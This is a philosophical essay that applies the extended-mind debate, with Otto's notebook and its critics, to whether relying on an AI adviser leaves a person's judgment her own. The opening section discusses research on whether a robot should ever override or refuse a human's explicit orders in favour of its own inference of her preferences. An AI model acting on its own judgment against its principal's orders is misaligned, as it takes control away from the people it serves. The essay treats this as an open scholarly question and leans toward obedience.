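# Can an AI adviser become part of a person's own judgment? The extended-mind argument and its critics

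## The question, and the notebook from which the argument starts

The extended-mind thesis, a position in the philosophy of mind, holds that a person's mind can include things outside the body. On this view, if a forgetful man carries a notebook everywhere and relies on it the way other people rely on memory, the notebook is literally part of his mind. Clark and Chalmers gave the argument its standard form in *The Extended Mind* (1998), and philosophers have disputed it ever since. The thesis also offers a reply to the worry that people who lean on an AI system for advice may stop judging for themselves.

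The worry has practical weight wherever an AI system acts on somebody's behalf. That person is the system's principal: the system acts for her, and her judgment should direct it. A system that does exactly what its principal orders can do no better than her orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, gave an early formal version of this point. In their model a human knows what she wants but sometimes orders the wrong thing, while a robot does not know what she wants and learns about it from her orders. They define the robot's "autonomy advantage" as the extra reward it can expect from its own choice over the reward from following the order:

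Δ = E[R(s, a) − R(s, o)]

Here s is the situation, a is the robot's action, o is the human's order, and R is the reward, which measures how well an action serves what the human wants. Whenever the robot obeys, a and o are the same action and Δ is zero, so a robot that always obeys never does better than the human's own decisions. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot in this model obeys blindly only if the human is perfectly rational. They also showed that the worse she is at ordering what she wants, the more a robot that infers her preferences can gain in the long run.

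For now, they advised designers to err on the side of obedience, because a robot whose model of human preferences leaves out something the human cares about can do worse than one that simply obeys. The matter is still open. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a machine should ever refuse an explicit order. It accepts that machines exist to do what people want, and that a machine that refuses may be the one in the wrong.

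Suppose designers keep the system obedient. How well it serves the principal then depends on how well she judges, so she has good reason to look for help. Some of that help will come from an AI adviser, meaning an AI system that tells her what is true or what to do and leaves the final step to her. Suppose a woman must decide whether to sell her late father's house. The adviser recommends selling, but she sees that the recommendation assumes she needs the money soon. She doesn't, so she decides to wait. If she had found the reasons sound, she might have sold. Either way, she would have made an advised judgment, which is her own judgment reached with help. Her brother asks the same question, is told to sell, and does so because he follows every answer the adviser gives him. He took the final step, but the adviser in effect made the judgment, so his is a replaced judgment. If he orders an obedient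 AI agent to put the house on the market, the agent is following the adviser through him.

Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, draw a similar contrast between users who always accept a moral adviser's recommendations and users who override them or follow them only after weighing the reasons. They also consider a reply based on the extended-mind thesis. If the adviser is always at hand, and the brother trusts it as he trusts his own memory, then it has become part of his mind, and its reasoning about the house is his own reasoning. It is therefore no longer an outsider taking over his judgment, and complaining that it judges in his place would be like complaining that his memory remembers in his place. On this view, the line between advised and replaced judgment would disappear for advisers that people have integrated closely enough into their lives.

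The strength of this reply depends on what it takes for something outside the skull to be part of a mind. Most proposed answers go back to the examples from 1998.

### Turning a shape on a screen

Clark and Chalmers begin with a person at a computer who has to work out whether a shape would fit into a socket. In the first case, she rotates the shape in her imagination. In the second, she can do that or press a button that rotates the image on the screen, which is somewhat faster. In the third, set in the future, she has a brain implant that rotates the image as fast as the computer did, and she chooses between the implant and ordinary imagination.

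Clark and Chalmers say the implant case is clearly on a par with the first, so the person with the implant is thinking when she uses it. But the button case has the same computational structure as the implant case, and differs only in that part of the work happens in the computer. Critics cannot dismiss the button case just by pointing out that the button is outside the skull, since the dispute is about whether the skull matters. Clark adds another case in *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the argument, in which a Martian is born with the fast-rotating equipment in its head. He expects that nobody would hesitate to call the Martian's rotations mental.

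The first two cases come from real life. In the video game Tetris, shapes fall down the screen and the player turns and shifts them to fill rows. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, found that a player can turn a shape through 90 degrees on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds, or about 300 if we allow another 200 for selecting the button. They estimated that the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds in the head, which Clark and Chalmers give as about 1,000. The mental figure comes from a pilot test in which three players looked at pairs of shapes and pressed one of two buttons to show whether the shapes matched or were mirror images. The further one shape was turned from the other, the longer the players took. Three people is a small sample, but the mental turn takes roughly three times as long, so the estimate could be well off and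 turning the shape on the screen would still be faster.

How the players used the button is more interesting than its speed, which alone would only show that it is convenient. They turned shapes more often than they needed to in order to place them, and sometimes they turned a shape before all of it was visible, when they could hardly have known where it would go. Turning a shape that early reveals its hidden parts 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner, and players did it more with shapes they could not yet tell apart by appearance or position. Kirsh and Maglio call such a move an epistemic action, a physical action whose main function is to improve thinking by reducing the memory it needs, the number of steps or the chance of error. A pragmatic action, by contrast, brings the player nearer to a physical goal.

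Clark and Chalmers build on this with what philosophers now call the parity principle. Suppose some part of the world carries out a process that we would, without hesitation, call part of thinking if it went on in the head. They claim that this process is part of thinking even when it goes on outside the head. The outside process does not have to work the way the brain does. Clark stresses that, under the principle, we should consider the job something does in guiding thought and behaviour and disregard its location.

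The Tetris measurements show players using the screen to spare themselves mental work. They do not establish the principle, because they are consistent with all the thinking happening inside the players' heads. The principle rests on the comparison with the implant.

Another, more ordinary reason to doubt that the button is part of anybody's mind is that the player leaves it behind when she stops playing. On this view, a person's real cognitive equipment is what she can bring to any task, wherever she is, and everything else is an optional extra. Clark and Chalmers accept that part of this is right. They agree that the coupling must be reliable, meaning that the resource has to be there when the person needs it. Most reliable coupling occurs inside the brain, but an engineer who always carries a slide rule on his belt has some of it too, and their second example has much more.

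### Otto and Inga

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Most people would agree that she believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. It was a standing belief, stored in her memory until she needed it.

Otto has Alzheimer's disease. He carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns, and looks things up in it when he needs them. When he hears about the same exhibition as Inga, he finds the museum's address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the entry did for him what memory did for her.

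Clark reports that the most common response to the case is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and came to believe the address itself when he read it. He calls this the "Otto 2-step" and asks why nobody says the same of Inga, that she believed only that her memory held the address and acquired a belief about the street when she recalled it. That sounds absurd, because Inga just uses her memory without needing beliefs about it. Clark says Otto uses his notebook in the same unreflecting way, so the extra step is as unnecessary in his case as in hers. The step would also have to be added to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does, since nearly all of it involves the notebook. Clark and Chalmers prefer the explanation without it: "In an explanation, simplicity is power."

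"The Extended Mind" argues for the description of Otto that explains more with less. If an opponent insists that ordinary English does not count Otto as a believer, the paper does not dispute the point. It proposes that people ought to use the word "belief" so that it covers Otto, because the wider notion picks out a more unified kind of thing and is more useful in explanations.

### The four conditions

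A person does not already believe everything she could look up. Clark and Chalmers list four features that they think make Otto's a clear case of belief.

1. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life. Where an entry would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it. A traveller who opens a guidebook once has a much weaker claim to a standing belief. Otto could lose the notebook or have a thief take it, but then Inga could have too much to drink, and nobody says that this risk robs her of her beliefs.
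2. He can get at the information without difficulty. He cannot read it in the dark or in the shower, which Clark and Chalmers compare to Inga's being asleep. A slow connection does no harm either. They imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory has only a poor link to the rest of her brain, and they say that she believes the address as long as she can reach it. If she needed a psychotherapist to bring it out, they would be more reluctant.
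3. On retrieving the information, he automatically endorses it. He reads the address and sets off. Clark spells this out: the user treats the information as about as trustworthy as a clear memory, and does not usually give it the critical scrutiny that he would give to other people's opinions.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did. Clark and Chalmers call the standing of this fourth feature "arguable", since a person might pick up a belief through subliminal perception, say, without ever having agreed to it. Clark's later list has only the first three.

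These are the trust-and-glue conditions, a name that goes back to Clark. Constancy and easy access are the glue, and the two kinds of endorsement are the trust. In the discussion under Aizawa's blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, a contributor who signs as "djc", evidently Chalmers, explains that "endorse" here means more or less to believe something consciously at that moment. So Otto meets the third condition if he reads the entry and finds himself believing it, and he doesn't also have to approve it.

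In the same discussion djc says that the list is not a definition, and that the four features are "certainly not necessary conditions". The 1998 paper supports this reading. It says that the features make the notion of belief clearly applicable to Otto, and that the notion gradually becomes less applicable as they are lost. Its example is the Filofax, a ring-bound personal organiser. A woman who rarely acts without consulting hers is close to Otto. If she often acts without opening it, or answers "I don't know" to questions that it could settle, its contents count less clearly among her beliefs. In intermediate cases there may be no fact of the matter about whether she believes them. Clark and Chalmers thought that the Internet would probably fail on several counts, except for somebody unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Clark's three conditions rule out a book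 in his home library and also mobile access to Google, which fails on automatic endorsement.

This looseness also affects arguments about AI advisers. An adviser might be part of one user's mind, clearly outside another's, and somewhere in between for a third. There might then be no definite answer to whether the third user's judgments are advised or replaced. Even the first step of the argument is unsettled for large language models, the systems that people now consult most. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the question of whether they meet the trust-and-glue conditions as a live research programme.

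Accuracy is not one of the four conditions, and could not be, because beliefs can be false. Another of the paper's characters, Twin Otto, illustrates this. He is exactly like Otto from the skin inwards, but he once mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum was on 51st Street. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address and walks to 51st Street. Clark and Chalmers use the pair to argue that beliefs are not wholly in the head, since the two men match on the inside and yet believe different things. But Twin Otto also meets the four conditions as well as Otto does. He always consults the notebook, finds the entry easily, believes it at once, and agreed to it when he wrote it down, so by those conditions he has a belief about where the museum is, even though it is false.

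The conditions therefore require reliable access and trust, but they don't require that the trust be deserved. An adviser that is regularly wrong could meet them as fully as one that is regularly right. This limits what the extended-mind reply can establish about an obedient AI system and its principal. If the reply succeeds, it shows that the judgment behind an order was the principal's own, but not that the judgment was good, and an obedient system will carry out an order even when the judgment behind it is bad.

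### Extended cognition, extended mind and the embedded view

The Tetris player and Otto support two different claims, which writers often treat as one. The Tetris player supports extended cognition, the claim that some cognitive processes, such as calculating, recalling or rotating a shape, run partly outside the body. Otto supports the extended mind, the stronger claim that mental states, especially beliefs, can consist partly of things outside the body. After discussing Tetris, Clark and Chalmers concede that a reader could accept their argument so far and still place all beliefs, desires and experiences in the brain. They then use Otto to argue that some mental states do extend beyond it, though they allow that conscious experience may depend entirely on what happens inside.

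Years later, in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers found the original wording too weak. He discusses Diva, a character of Clark's, who loses the ability to do division after slight brain damage and regains it through an external silicon circuit connected to her brain. Even leading opponents of the thesis agree that Diva's dividing would take place partly in the circuit. Chalmers concludes that the dispute must be about how the outside thing connects to the person. Otto reads his notebook and writes in it, and the Tetris player watches the screen and presses a key. Chalmers proposes that the thesis worth arguing about is that outside things can partly make up a person's mental states and processes through her perception of them and action on them. Most AI advisers would fall under this version, because their users type or speak to them and read or hear the replies.

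The rival to both claims is the embedded view. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, defines it as the view that cognitive processes depend very heavily, and in unexpected ways, on outside props and the structure of the surroundings. In his example, a man wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room. He could keep a detailed picture of the whole room in his head and search it for her face, but glancing round for the one thing that moves is far less work. The room has simplified his problem, but on the embedded view the solving still goes on inside him. According to Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018), in *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, supporters of the extended mind hold that some of what we used to call the environment is literally part of the agent's mind, and supporters of the embedded view deny this.

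Both sides can accept the Tetris timings and all of Otto's daily routine. Rupert treats the two views as competing explanations of the same facts, and he thinks that if the extended view explains no more than the embedded one, researchers should keep the embedded one because it departs less from established theory. The choice matters a lot for the principal and her adviser, because if the embedded view is right, the adviser stays outside her however much she relies on it, and one can always ask whether she made the judgment or merely passed it on.

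### From a stored address to a new judgment

Otto had already learned the address, accepted it and written it in his notebook, and the argument is about where the belief was between the writing and the reading. But people mostly go to an adviser for something they do not have yet. The woman with her father's house has no earlier view about whether to sell it. The adviser's recommendation to sell is new to her, so she cannot have endorsed it before, and the fourth condition is not met.

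A defender can drop the fourth condition, as Clark did, but the other three still concern whether someone already believes something before looking it up. It is implausible that the woman believed on Monday what the adviser will tell her on Friday, because on Monday she had not asked and no answer existed anywhere.

The Tetris player is a better precedent in this respect, because she rotates shapes during the game and the result is new each time. Chalmers points out that mental rotation is not a standing state, but he insists that any good statement of the thesis must cover it. The button only rotates the shape, though. The player decides when to press it, looks at the result, and judges whether the shape will fit. An adviser that recommends selling the house has done the part of the work that corresponds to judging the fit.

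An argument that such an adviser belongs to its user's mind therefore has to combine the idea from Tetris that a process outside the head can be part of someone's thinking with the idea from Otto that steady, unquestioning reliance makes an outside resource one's own. Neither example contains both. Otto trusts an entry that he once checked himself, and the Tetris player never delegates the final judgment.

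## Otto's critics: helping a mind and being part of one

If Otto's notebook is not part of his mind, it is hard to see how an AI adviser could be part of anyone's. Most critics accept that Otto relies on and trusts the notebook, but deny that this makes it part of his mind.

### Coupling and borrowed meaning

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa make the best-known objection to the extended mind. They accuse its supporters of inferring that something is part of a thinker's mind from the fact that it is coupled to the thinker, and they call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. Coupling here means a causal connection, such as Otto's habit of consulting his notebook. They illustrate the fallacy with a joke, asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answering on Clark's behalf that it was coupled to the mathematician. As a counterexample, they point out that the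 nerve cells that run to a muscle are coupled to it, because they release chemicals that make it contract, but are not part of it.

In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark answers the joke about the thinking pencil by applying it to a brain cell. It would be absurd to say that a single neuron in a monkey's visual system thinks it sees a spiral because it is coupled to the monkey, yet the neuron is part of what the monkey thinks with. Since a part of a thinker doesn't have to think, Clark only needed to explain when something becomes part of a larger system that thinks. The trust-and-glue conditions were meant to do that. He adds that his critics need coupling too. Even if an object is the right kind of thing to be part of a mind, something has to determine whose mind it is part of, and it is hard to see what could do that except its connections.

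This deals with the joke, but the example of the nerve and the muscle still shows that a close connection is sometimes not enough. Clark agrees, which is why he sets conditions. Adams and Aizawa think no condition on the connection could be enough, because whether something can be part of a mind depends on its own nature. They hold that a thinking process must involve some meaning that doesn't depend on people's agreement, as a thought about a tree does. Words and stop signs mean what they do because people agreed on it, and the ink in Otto's notebook has only this kind of meaning. Adams and Aizawa accept that minds could extend in principle, but say the evidence is against this happening in humans.

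In reply, Clark imagines Martians who store pictures of the printed pages they see and later read them in their heads. A stored picture of a page has only borrowed meaning, but we would surely count it as part of the Martian's memory. And when Otto reads his notebook, the usual brain processes start up, with whatever unborrowed meaning they have. Perhaps a thinking process as a whole must involve some unborrowed meaning, but it doesn't follow that every part must. This reply seems right, and it leaves the borrowed-meaning objection with little force against Otto.

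The objection is weaker still against an AI adviser. The sentences it prints get their meaning from convention, as Otto's handwriting does, but its internal workings may not. Adams and Aizawa point out that a community can agree that a yellow flag means surrender because people can pick out the flag, whereas nobody can pick out a group of neurons and fix its meaning by agreement. Nobody fixed the meanings of the numbers inside a trained language model by agreement either. Those numbers may have no meaning at all, but if they have any, it is not obviously borrowed from convention the way a stop sign's is.

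### The operator who knows every number

Rupert argues in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* that the conditions are too broad. His example is directory assistance, a service in which an operator looked up a telephone number and read it out. Otto can always ring the operator, gets through easily, and believes the number he hears. That meets the first three conditions, so Otto would already have a true belief about the telephone number of every listed person, including thousands he has never heard of. Philosophers call this result cognitive bloat.

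The fourth condition, past endorsement, would exclude the operator, since Otto never endorsed those numbers. Rupert thinks the extended view cannot rely on this condition. Ordinary beliefs do not require conscious endorsement, he argues, so requiring it only for beliefs stored outside the head would be arbitrary. Conscious endorsement also happens inside the person. If an entry counts as a belief only after this internal step, what is inside the person has special authority, and it becomes natural to call the notebook a tool that Otto uses. Rupert also considers a weaker condition, suggested to him by the philosopher William Lycan, that the person need only have caused the entries to exist. He replies that one keystroke can create an enormous database whose contents the person has never grasped.

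The keystroke is similar to the woman asking her AI adviser whether to sell her late father's house. An adviser that answers almost any question is also like an operator with a nearly unlimited directory. Her brother accepts every answer he gets, so by the first three conditions he would already have beliefs about nearly everything he could ask.

Clark and Chalmers could perhaps repair the list. Rupert's second point is that even a repaired version would have to explain something that the embedded view does not, and he looks for it in research on memory. In one kind of experiment, people learn a list of married couples, such as John and Sally, and then hear that everybody has divorced and remarried, and that John is now with Mary. They learn the new couples more slowly because the old ones interfere. Somebody who writes both lists in a notebook doesn't have this problem. Psychologists have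 also found that people remember a pair of words such as "cow" and "ball" better if they make up a sentence linking them than if they read one, but it is hard to see why making up the sentence would help anybody find it on a page.

Rupert did not run the notebook versions of these experiments, though there is little doubt how they would turn out. He concludes that remembering and looking things up are different kinds of process, and that a broad category covering both would explain very little. The embedded view is therefore the simpler explanation of the same facts.

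Adams and Aizawa had made a similar argument against Clark, doubting that any interesting laws could cover both brains and tools. Clark answers that the information in the notebook only has to guide Otto roughly as a belief would. An alien whose memories never faded, unlike ours, would still have beliefs. Clark also suspects that processes inside the brain differ from one another as much as any of them differs from a notebook. For instance, consciously seeing something and unconsciously using sight to guide movement may involve quite different computations.

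Whether Otto's notebook can hold his beliefs largely depends on how much detail we include when describing what a belief does. The notebook doesn't qualify if the description includes the way old memories interfere with new ones, but both it and the operator qualify if the person only has to trust the information and act on it. In *Extended cognition and constitution*, Kirchhoff treats this as a general problem for arguments based on similar function, which he thinks end either in cognitive bloat or in a deadlock over the right level of detail. Clark prefers the less detailed description and admits that he doesn't know how to argue further with people whose intuitions differ.

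### Gertler and the beliefs nobody is thinking about

A critic can also accept that notebook and memory are on a par and draw the opposite conclusion. Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, sets out the argument from Otto roughly like this:

1. The notes play the same part in explaining what Otto does as the standing beliefs stored in his brain.
2. The standing beliefs stored in his brain are states of his mind.
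3. Whatever plays the same part as a state of his mind is itself a state of his mind.

It follows that the notes are states of Otto's mind. Gertler rejects this conclusion, and so gives up the second premise. She holds that a person's mind, in the sense that matters for who that person is, consists only of occurrent states, meaning the thoughts, sensations and desires the person is having now. Inga's stored memory of the address is outside her mind in this sense until she thinks of it, and Otto's note is likewise outside his.

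Part of her case is that the notes help explain what Otto or Twin Otto does only by affecting what he thinks at the time. Otto walks to 53rd Street because reading his note gave him the thought that the museum is there. Twin Otto wrote "51st" by mistake, but if he misread it as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street too.

Gertler also imagines Elsa, whose thoughts a demon controls. The demon is always there, the beliefs he chooses reach her without effort, and she cannot help accepting them. There is even a kind of past endorsement, because Elsa once thought the demon was virtuous and let him choose her beliefs as he liked. The four conditions therefore make him part of her mind. But if Elsa suspects that something outside her is controlling her thoughts, surely she is right.

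In another of her cases, Otto shares the notebook with a twin, Ingo, and each trusts the other's entries as he trusts his own. Their minds would then overlap, and Ingo could find out what Otto believes in the same way Otto does. Clark answers the worry about access by arguing that Inga's memory is private only because of how brains happen to be built, and that her memories would still be hers if a machine let other people look into them.

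Elsa is a harder case for him, and she is more like someone with an AI adviser than Otto is. The demon makes up her beliefs as the adviser makes up its recommendations, and the brother has given the adviser much the same freedom.

A serious drawback of Gertler's view is that it places nearly everything Inga knows outside her mind. Clark and Chalmers had objected that such a view reduces the self to a bundle of passing states with little to hold them together. Gertler replies that a common source can unite these states without being one of them, as a factory unites the cars it makes.

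Her view clearly distinguishes the brother from the sister. Both have thoughts about selling when they read the recommendation, but only the sister's mind also contains the weighing of the reasons. This may be the wrong place to draw the line between advised and replaced judgment, because an experienced estate agent might see at once that the house should be sold, without consciously weighing anything. On this view, the agent's years of experience would count as an outside source, just as the adviser does, and her judgment would seem no more her own than the brother's.

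### Who has the final say

The philosopher Keith Butler objected in 1998 that control always lies inside the head. In his view, Otto's notebook may contribute to a decision, but it is not part of the system that thinks, because Otto's brain makes the decision. The same objection is easy to make about an AI adviser, which by definition leaves the final decision to the person it advises.

Clark replies by applying Butler's test inside the head. If only the frontal lobes had the final say over what a person does, the test would exclude the rest of her brain from her mind. If no part of the brain has the final say, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett has sometimes suggested, the test would imply that she has no mind at all. Inga's memory doesn't make decisions either, but it supplies the information she uses to make them. Without its memories and standing beliefs, a self would be little more than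 a set of control processes.

This is a good answer to Butler about the notebook, because it shows that a thing can be part of a mind without taking the final step in a decision. It doesn't show that the adviser is part of one. It also undermines a defence the brother might offer, that the judgment was his because he took the final step. If the final step doesn't determine what is part of the mind, it is not clear why it should determine whose judgment it was.

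Butler thought the notebook had too little control to be part of Otto's mind. A critic of advisers can also make the opposite objection, that the brother's adviser has too much. The adviser tells the brother what to decide, and he does it. Clark's comparison with memory doesn't cover this, because Inga's memory gives her an address and she still has to decide whether to go to the museum.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny had argued that notebooks lie in a shared space where other people can tamper with them, so we guard against deception when we use them, which we never need to do with memory. Clark replies that people often do not guard against it, and that the less they do, the more the outside source works like an inner one. If Otto noticed tampering and became cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. By this standard, the adviser is part of the brother's mind because he never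 examines what it assumes, but not part of the sister's, because she does.

### Tests that do not depend on likeness

Other supporters of the extended view now argue from integration rather than from a likeness between notebook and memory. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended cognition* describes this second wave of arguments, based on the claim that in some tasks brain, body and surroundings are so tightly intertwined that they count as a single system.

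One idea in this family is complementarity. Miłkowski and colleagues argue that people tend to integrate tools into their thinking when the tools offer something their brains do not. Rupert's memory experiments are then no longer a problem, since Otto's notebook is useful precisely because old entries don't interfere with new ones. An adviser also qualifies if it can compare more house sales than its user could remember. But supporters of the embedded view also expect people to pick tools that do what they can't, so complementarity alone doesn't distinguish a part of the mind from a tool it uses. Complementarity also requires both sides to contribute, and the brother contributes little more than a question and a signature.

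According to Miłkowski and colleagues, other theorists look for integration in the way a person physically handles the tool. The Tetris player fits this account well, because turning the shape is a step in working out where it goes. So does Otto when he writes and leafs through his notes. A woman who types out her problem to an AI adviser, sees from the answer that she has put it badly and tries again is also doing some of her thinking by typing.

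Palermos (2013), in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, proposes a stricter test, continuous reciprocal causation. The person and the outside thing must keep affecting each other throughout the task. Their contributions are then non-linear, which means roughly that we can't find the result by adding together what each would do alone. Palermos treats this interaction as necessary and sufficient for extended cognition. He accepts that the test may exclude shopping lists and directory services, so Rupert's operator is no longer a counterexample.

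A requirement of continuous two-way exchange may exclude Otto's notebook as well as a long shopping list. When Otto looks up the museum, the notebook affects him, but he doesn't change the entry. He did affect the notebook when he wrote in it, perhaps months earlier, but that is hardly a continuous exchange.

An adviser that converses does much better. The woman describes the house, the adviser asks about her finances, and her answer changes its next suggestion, which changes what she asks. If it also remembers earlier conversations and adapts to her, its advice and her decisions shape each other over months. Rupert argued that no notebook could store a conversation for somebody taking part in it, because she would constantly be writing and flipping through pages. An adviser can keep the record and answer from it within seconds. People and advisers take turns, with pauses between, so the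 interaction is not strictly continuous. But two friends talking also take turns, and it would be odd if the pauses mattered that much.

By the test of two-way causation, then, the adviser has a stronger claim to be part of a mind than Otto's notebook does. It also has a stronger claim to be part of the sister's mind than the brother's, because he asks once, reads the answer and obeys, as people did with directory assistance. Clark's standard of low defences gives the opposite result, counting the adviser as part of the brother's mind but not the sister's. Anyone who argues that an adviser belongs to its user's mind has to choose between the two tests or require both, in which case the user must argue with the adviser at length and then trust it without question.

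Mutual manipulability is a related test that researchers could run. *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, a short proposal without results, credits it to Kaplan (2012). By this test, a component is part of a mechanism if changing the component changes what the mechanism does and changing the mechanism changes the component. Under the proposal, researchers would alter a language model's memory or training and see whether its user's reasoning changes, then alter the user's goals or prompts and see whether the model's outputs and inner workings change.

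Otto's notebook easily passes the first half of the test, because changing "53rd" to "51st" sends him to the wrong street. It passes the second half when he has something new to write down, but hardly at all when he only reads. The adviser passes both halves, but so would the telephone operator, since Otto dials whatever number she reads out and she looks up whoever he asks for. The proposal also requires a high degree of integration, measured along eight dimensions taken from the philosopher Richard Heersmink, and it would have to rely mainly on this requirement to exclude the operator.

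Kirchhoff (2017), in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, argues that mutual manipulability is a case of continuous reciprocal causation, in which two things continuously affect each other, and that in such systems a cause can, in the right circumstances, also be a part. If he is right, Adams and Aizawa cannot dismiss an adviser that converses with its user by saying that it merely affects the user's thinking, though they could still say this about Otto's notebook.

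### An adviser that shapes every decision

Suppose the woman goes on to discuss every decision with an adviser that has learned her habits, and would have made most of them differently without it. A believer in the embedded view can grant all this and still say that the adviser is outside her mind. Rupert points out that nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that this economy was not part of the invasion. The comparison is weaker for an adviser, because an adviser can respond to the woman and the economy of the 1920s could not respond to the invasion.

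He has a better argument about an adviser that does respond. Psychologists want to explain abilities that people take with them from one situation to the next. A child who learns to walk on one floor can walk on others, so it makes sense to study the child and treat the floors as things she walks on. Similarly, we can ask what the woman could decide if she changed advisers or had none for a month. Supporters of the extended mind will answer that a brain injury can also take away abilities, even though the injured tissue was part of the mind. That is fair, so losing an ability along with the adviser doesn't settle where her mind ends, though it does show how much of the judging she had been doing.

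Perhaps nothing settles where a mind ends. *Causal versus constitutivo* (2018) argues that the two sides have no basic agreement on the terms of the dispute, which makes it undecidable and weakens both positions. Even so, the embedded view keeps one advantage for anyone who wants to know whose judgment it was. Suppose the adviser's reasons for selling had been sound, and brother and sister had both sold. If each sibling and the adviser count as one thinking system, the two systems reached the same decision for the same reasons. To explain why the sister would have caught a false assumption and the brother would not, we have to separate what each person did from what the adviser did. Supporters of the extended mind can do this too, because parts of a system can do different work. But they then have to draw a line between the person and the adviser inside the system, and they can ask whether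 the person judged or only passed on a judgment.

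## Judging with other people's help: spouses, accountants and expert procedures

An AI adviser that compares recent house sales and recommends selling does the work of an estate agent or a sensible friend. Its nearest precedent is therefore another person, and "The Extended Mind", the paper that made the original argument, already discusses whether other people can be part of someone's mind.

### Spouses, waiters and doctors

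Clark and Chalmers ask whether cognition can be socially extended, meaning that the states of other thinkers partly make up a person's own mental states. They see no reason why not, at least in principle. Their main example is a couple so interdependent that one partner's beliefs do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. They cite a real case from the New York Times. John Wooden, a former basketball coach, went with his wife Nell to 36 consecutive Final Fours, the closing rounds of the American college championship. He rarely remembered a name and she rarely forgot one, so she recognised people for him in the crowded lobbies.

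Clark and Chalmers say that a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility matters most. A relationship may have these features in only one area of life. The waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a customer's beliefs about which meals he likes best, and a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator might hold other kinds of beliefs.

The three features roughly match the first three trust-and-glue conditions. They omit past endorsement, which matters for the accountant because she works out things her client never knew, whereas Nell Wooden and the waiter mostly supply things the other person once knew.

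A footnote about doctors goes further, using the philosopher Tyler Burge's example of a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. His belief is false, because arthritis affects only joints. Clark and Chalmers imagine that he always defers to his doctor when he acts on his disease. They tentatively suggest that he would then have something like a true belief that he has some other disease in his thigh. If they are right, a diagnosis that only the doctor has made can count as the patient's belief, even while the patient thinks he has arthritis. This is the closest case in the 1998 paper to an AI adviser whose advice the user always follows.

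Other philosophers have used examples closer to the notebook. Tollefsen (2006), in *From extended mind to collective mind*, used the extended-mind thesis to defend the idea that groups can have minds. Her example, which the blog post *You and your significant other* (2015) quotes at length, is the absent-minded Olaf and his wife of thirty years, another Inga. She is always with him and tells him when his appointments are and what his teaching assistant is called. He believes her at once, and even asks her to confirm what he remembers himself. Tollefsen argues that Inga meets all four conditions, including past endorsement, because Olaf had accepted the information earlier and asked her to remember it. She writes that "Inga is not making it up as she goes along." An accountant who advises on a new tax question is, in a sense, making it up as she goes along, because her client has not accepted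 the answer before.

### Alexis and the legal system

Gallagher (2013), in *The socially extended mind*, moves from stored beliefs to judgment. He objects that Clark took his conditions from beliefs and then applied them to all thinking, although judging, interpreting and solving problems are activities. His own example, from earlier work with Anthony Crisafi, is about a woman called Alexis. She has a set of facts and a collection of evidence, and has to judge whether somebody's claim is legitimate. Gallagher describes three versions:

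1. Alexis weighs the evidence in her head and goes by her own sense of fairness.
2. Experts specify the questions or considerations that she can address.
3. Experts also give her possible answers and a set of rules to follow in deciding.

Alexis does less of the thinking in each version than in the last. Gallagher still concludes that her thinking extends beyond her head in all three, because even in the first version other people set the task and presented the evidence. In the third, the experts may not be thinking very hard either. They may take answers and rules that earlier lawyers and judges left in the legal system. When people engage with such a system in the right way, he says, "the system does some of the cognitive work."

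Shaun Gallagher calls the legal system a "mental institution", meaning that people use it to do a kind of thinking that would not exist without it. Research practices and cultural institutions are other examples. Gallagher and Crisafi trace the idea in *Mental Institutions* to Hegel, who regarded social institutions as pieces of mind that people had put into the world.

Gallagher accepts that many things influence a judgment without being part of it. He cites a study of judges whose share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent to nearly zero between one food break and the next, then returned to about 65 per cent after they ate. Hunger may have caused some of those rulings, but he doesn't count it as part of the judging, because a judge can reach a legal judgment hungry or full. He does count the rules of evidence, because a decision reached without them would not be a legal judgment.

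This is one reason Gallagher prefers an enactive account of the mind to Clark's functionalist one. A functionalist defines a mental state by the job it does, so it is natural to ask whether something outside the head does the same job as something inside it. But nobody could make a legal judgment without a legal system, so there is no internal version to compare. On an enactive account, a living creature thinks by engaging with its surroundings, as a man digs with his muscles, a shovel and the ground. The digging extends across all three, but nobody says that the shovel extends his muscles. Gallagher thinks this also deals with cognitive bloat, because the legal system is part of Alexis's thinking only while she is actively working with it.

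Gallagher also rejects automatic endorsement as a condition. If consulting a notebook is thinking, he finds it strange that checking what it says, which is also thinking, should stop the consulting from counting as thinking. This argument would help in the case of the sister and her late father's house, where the adviser fell outside her mind by Clark's standard because she examined its advice. But it is less helpful when the resource is a person. Everybody agrees that an accountant's reasoning is thinking. The dispute is over whether it is the client's thinking, and adding the client's own thinking to it does not settle that.

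### Whether Alexis still judges

In the third version, the answer depends on the rules. If they require Alexis to reject any claim that arrives after thirty days, she only has to read a date. If they require her to allow a claim when the claimant acted in good faith, she still has to decide what the evidence shows about this claimant, and people following the same rule could disagree. Gallagher's description covers both cases, but Alexis clearly judges in the good-faith case, however much the experts have given her. In the thirty-day case, the people who wrote the rule made nearly all of the judgment.

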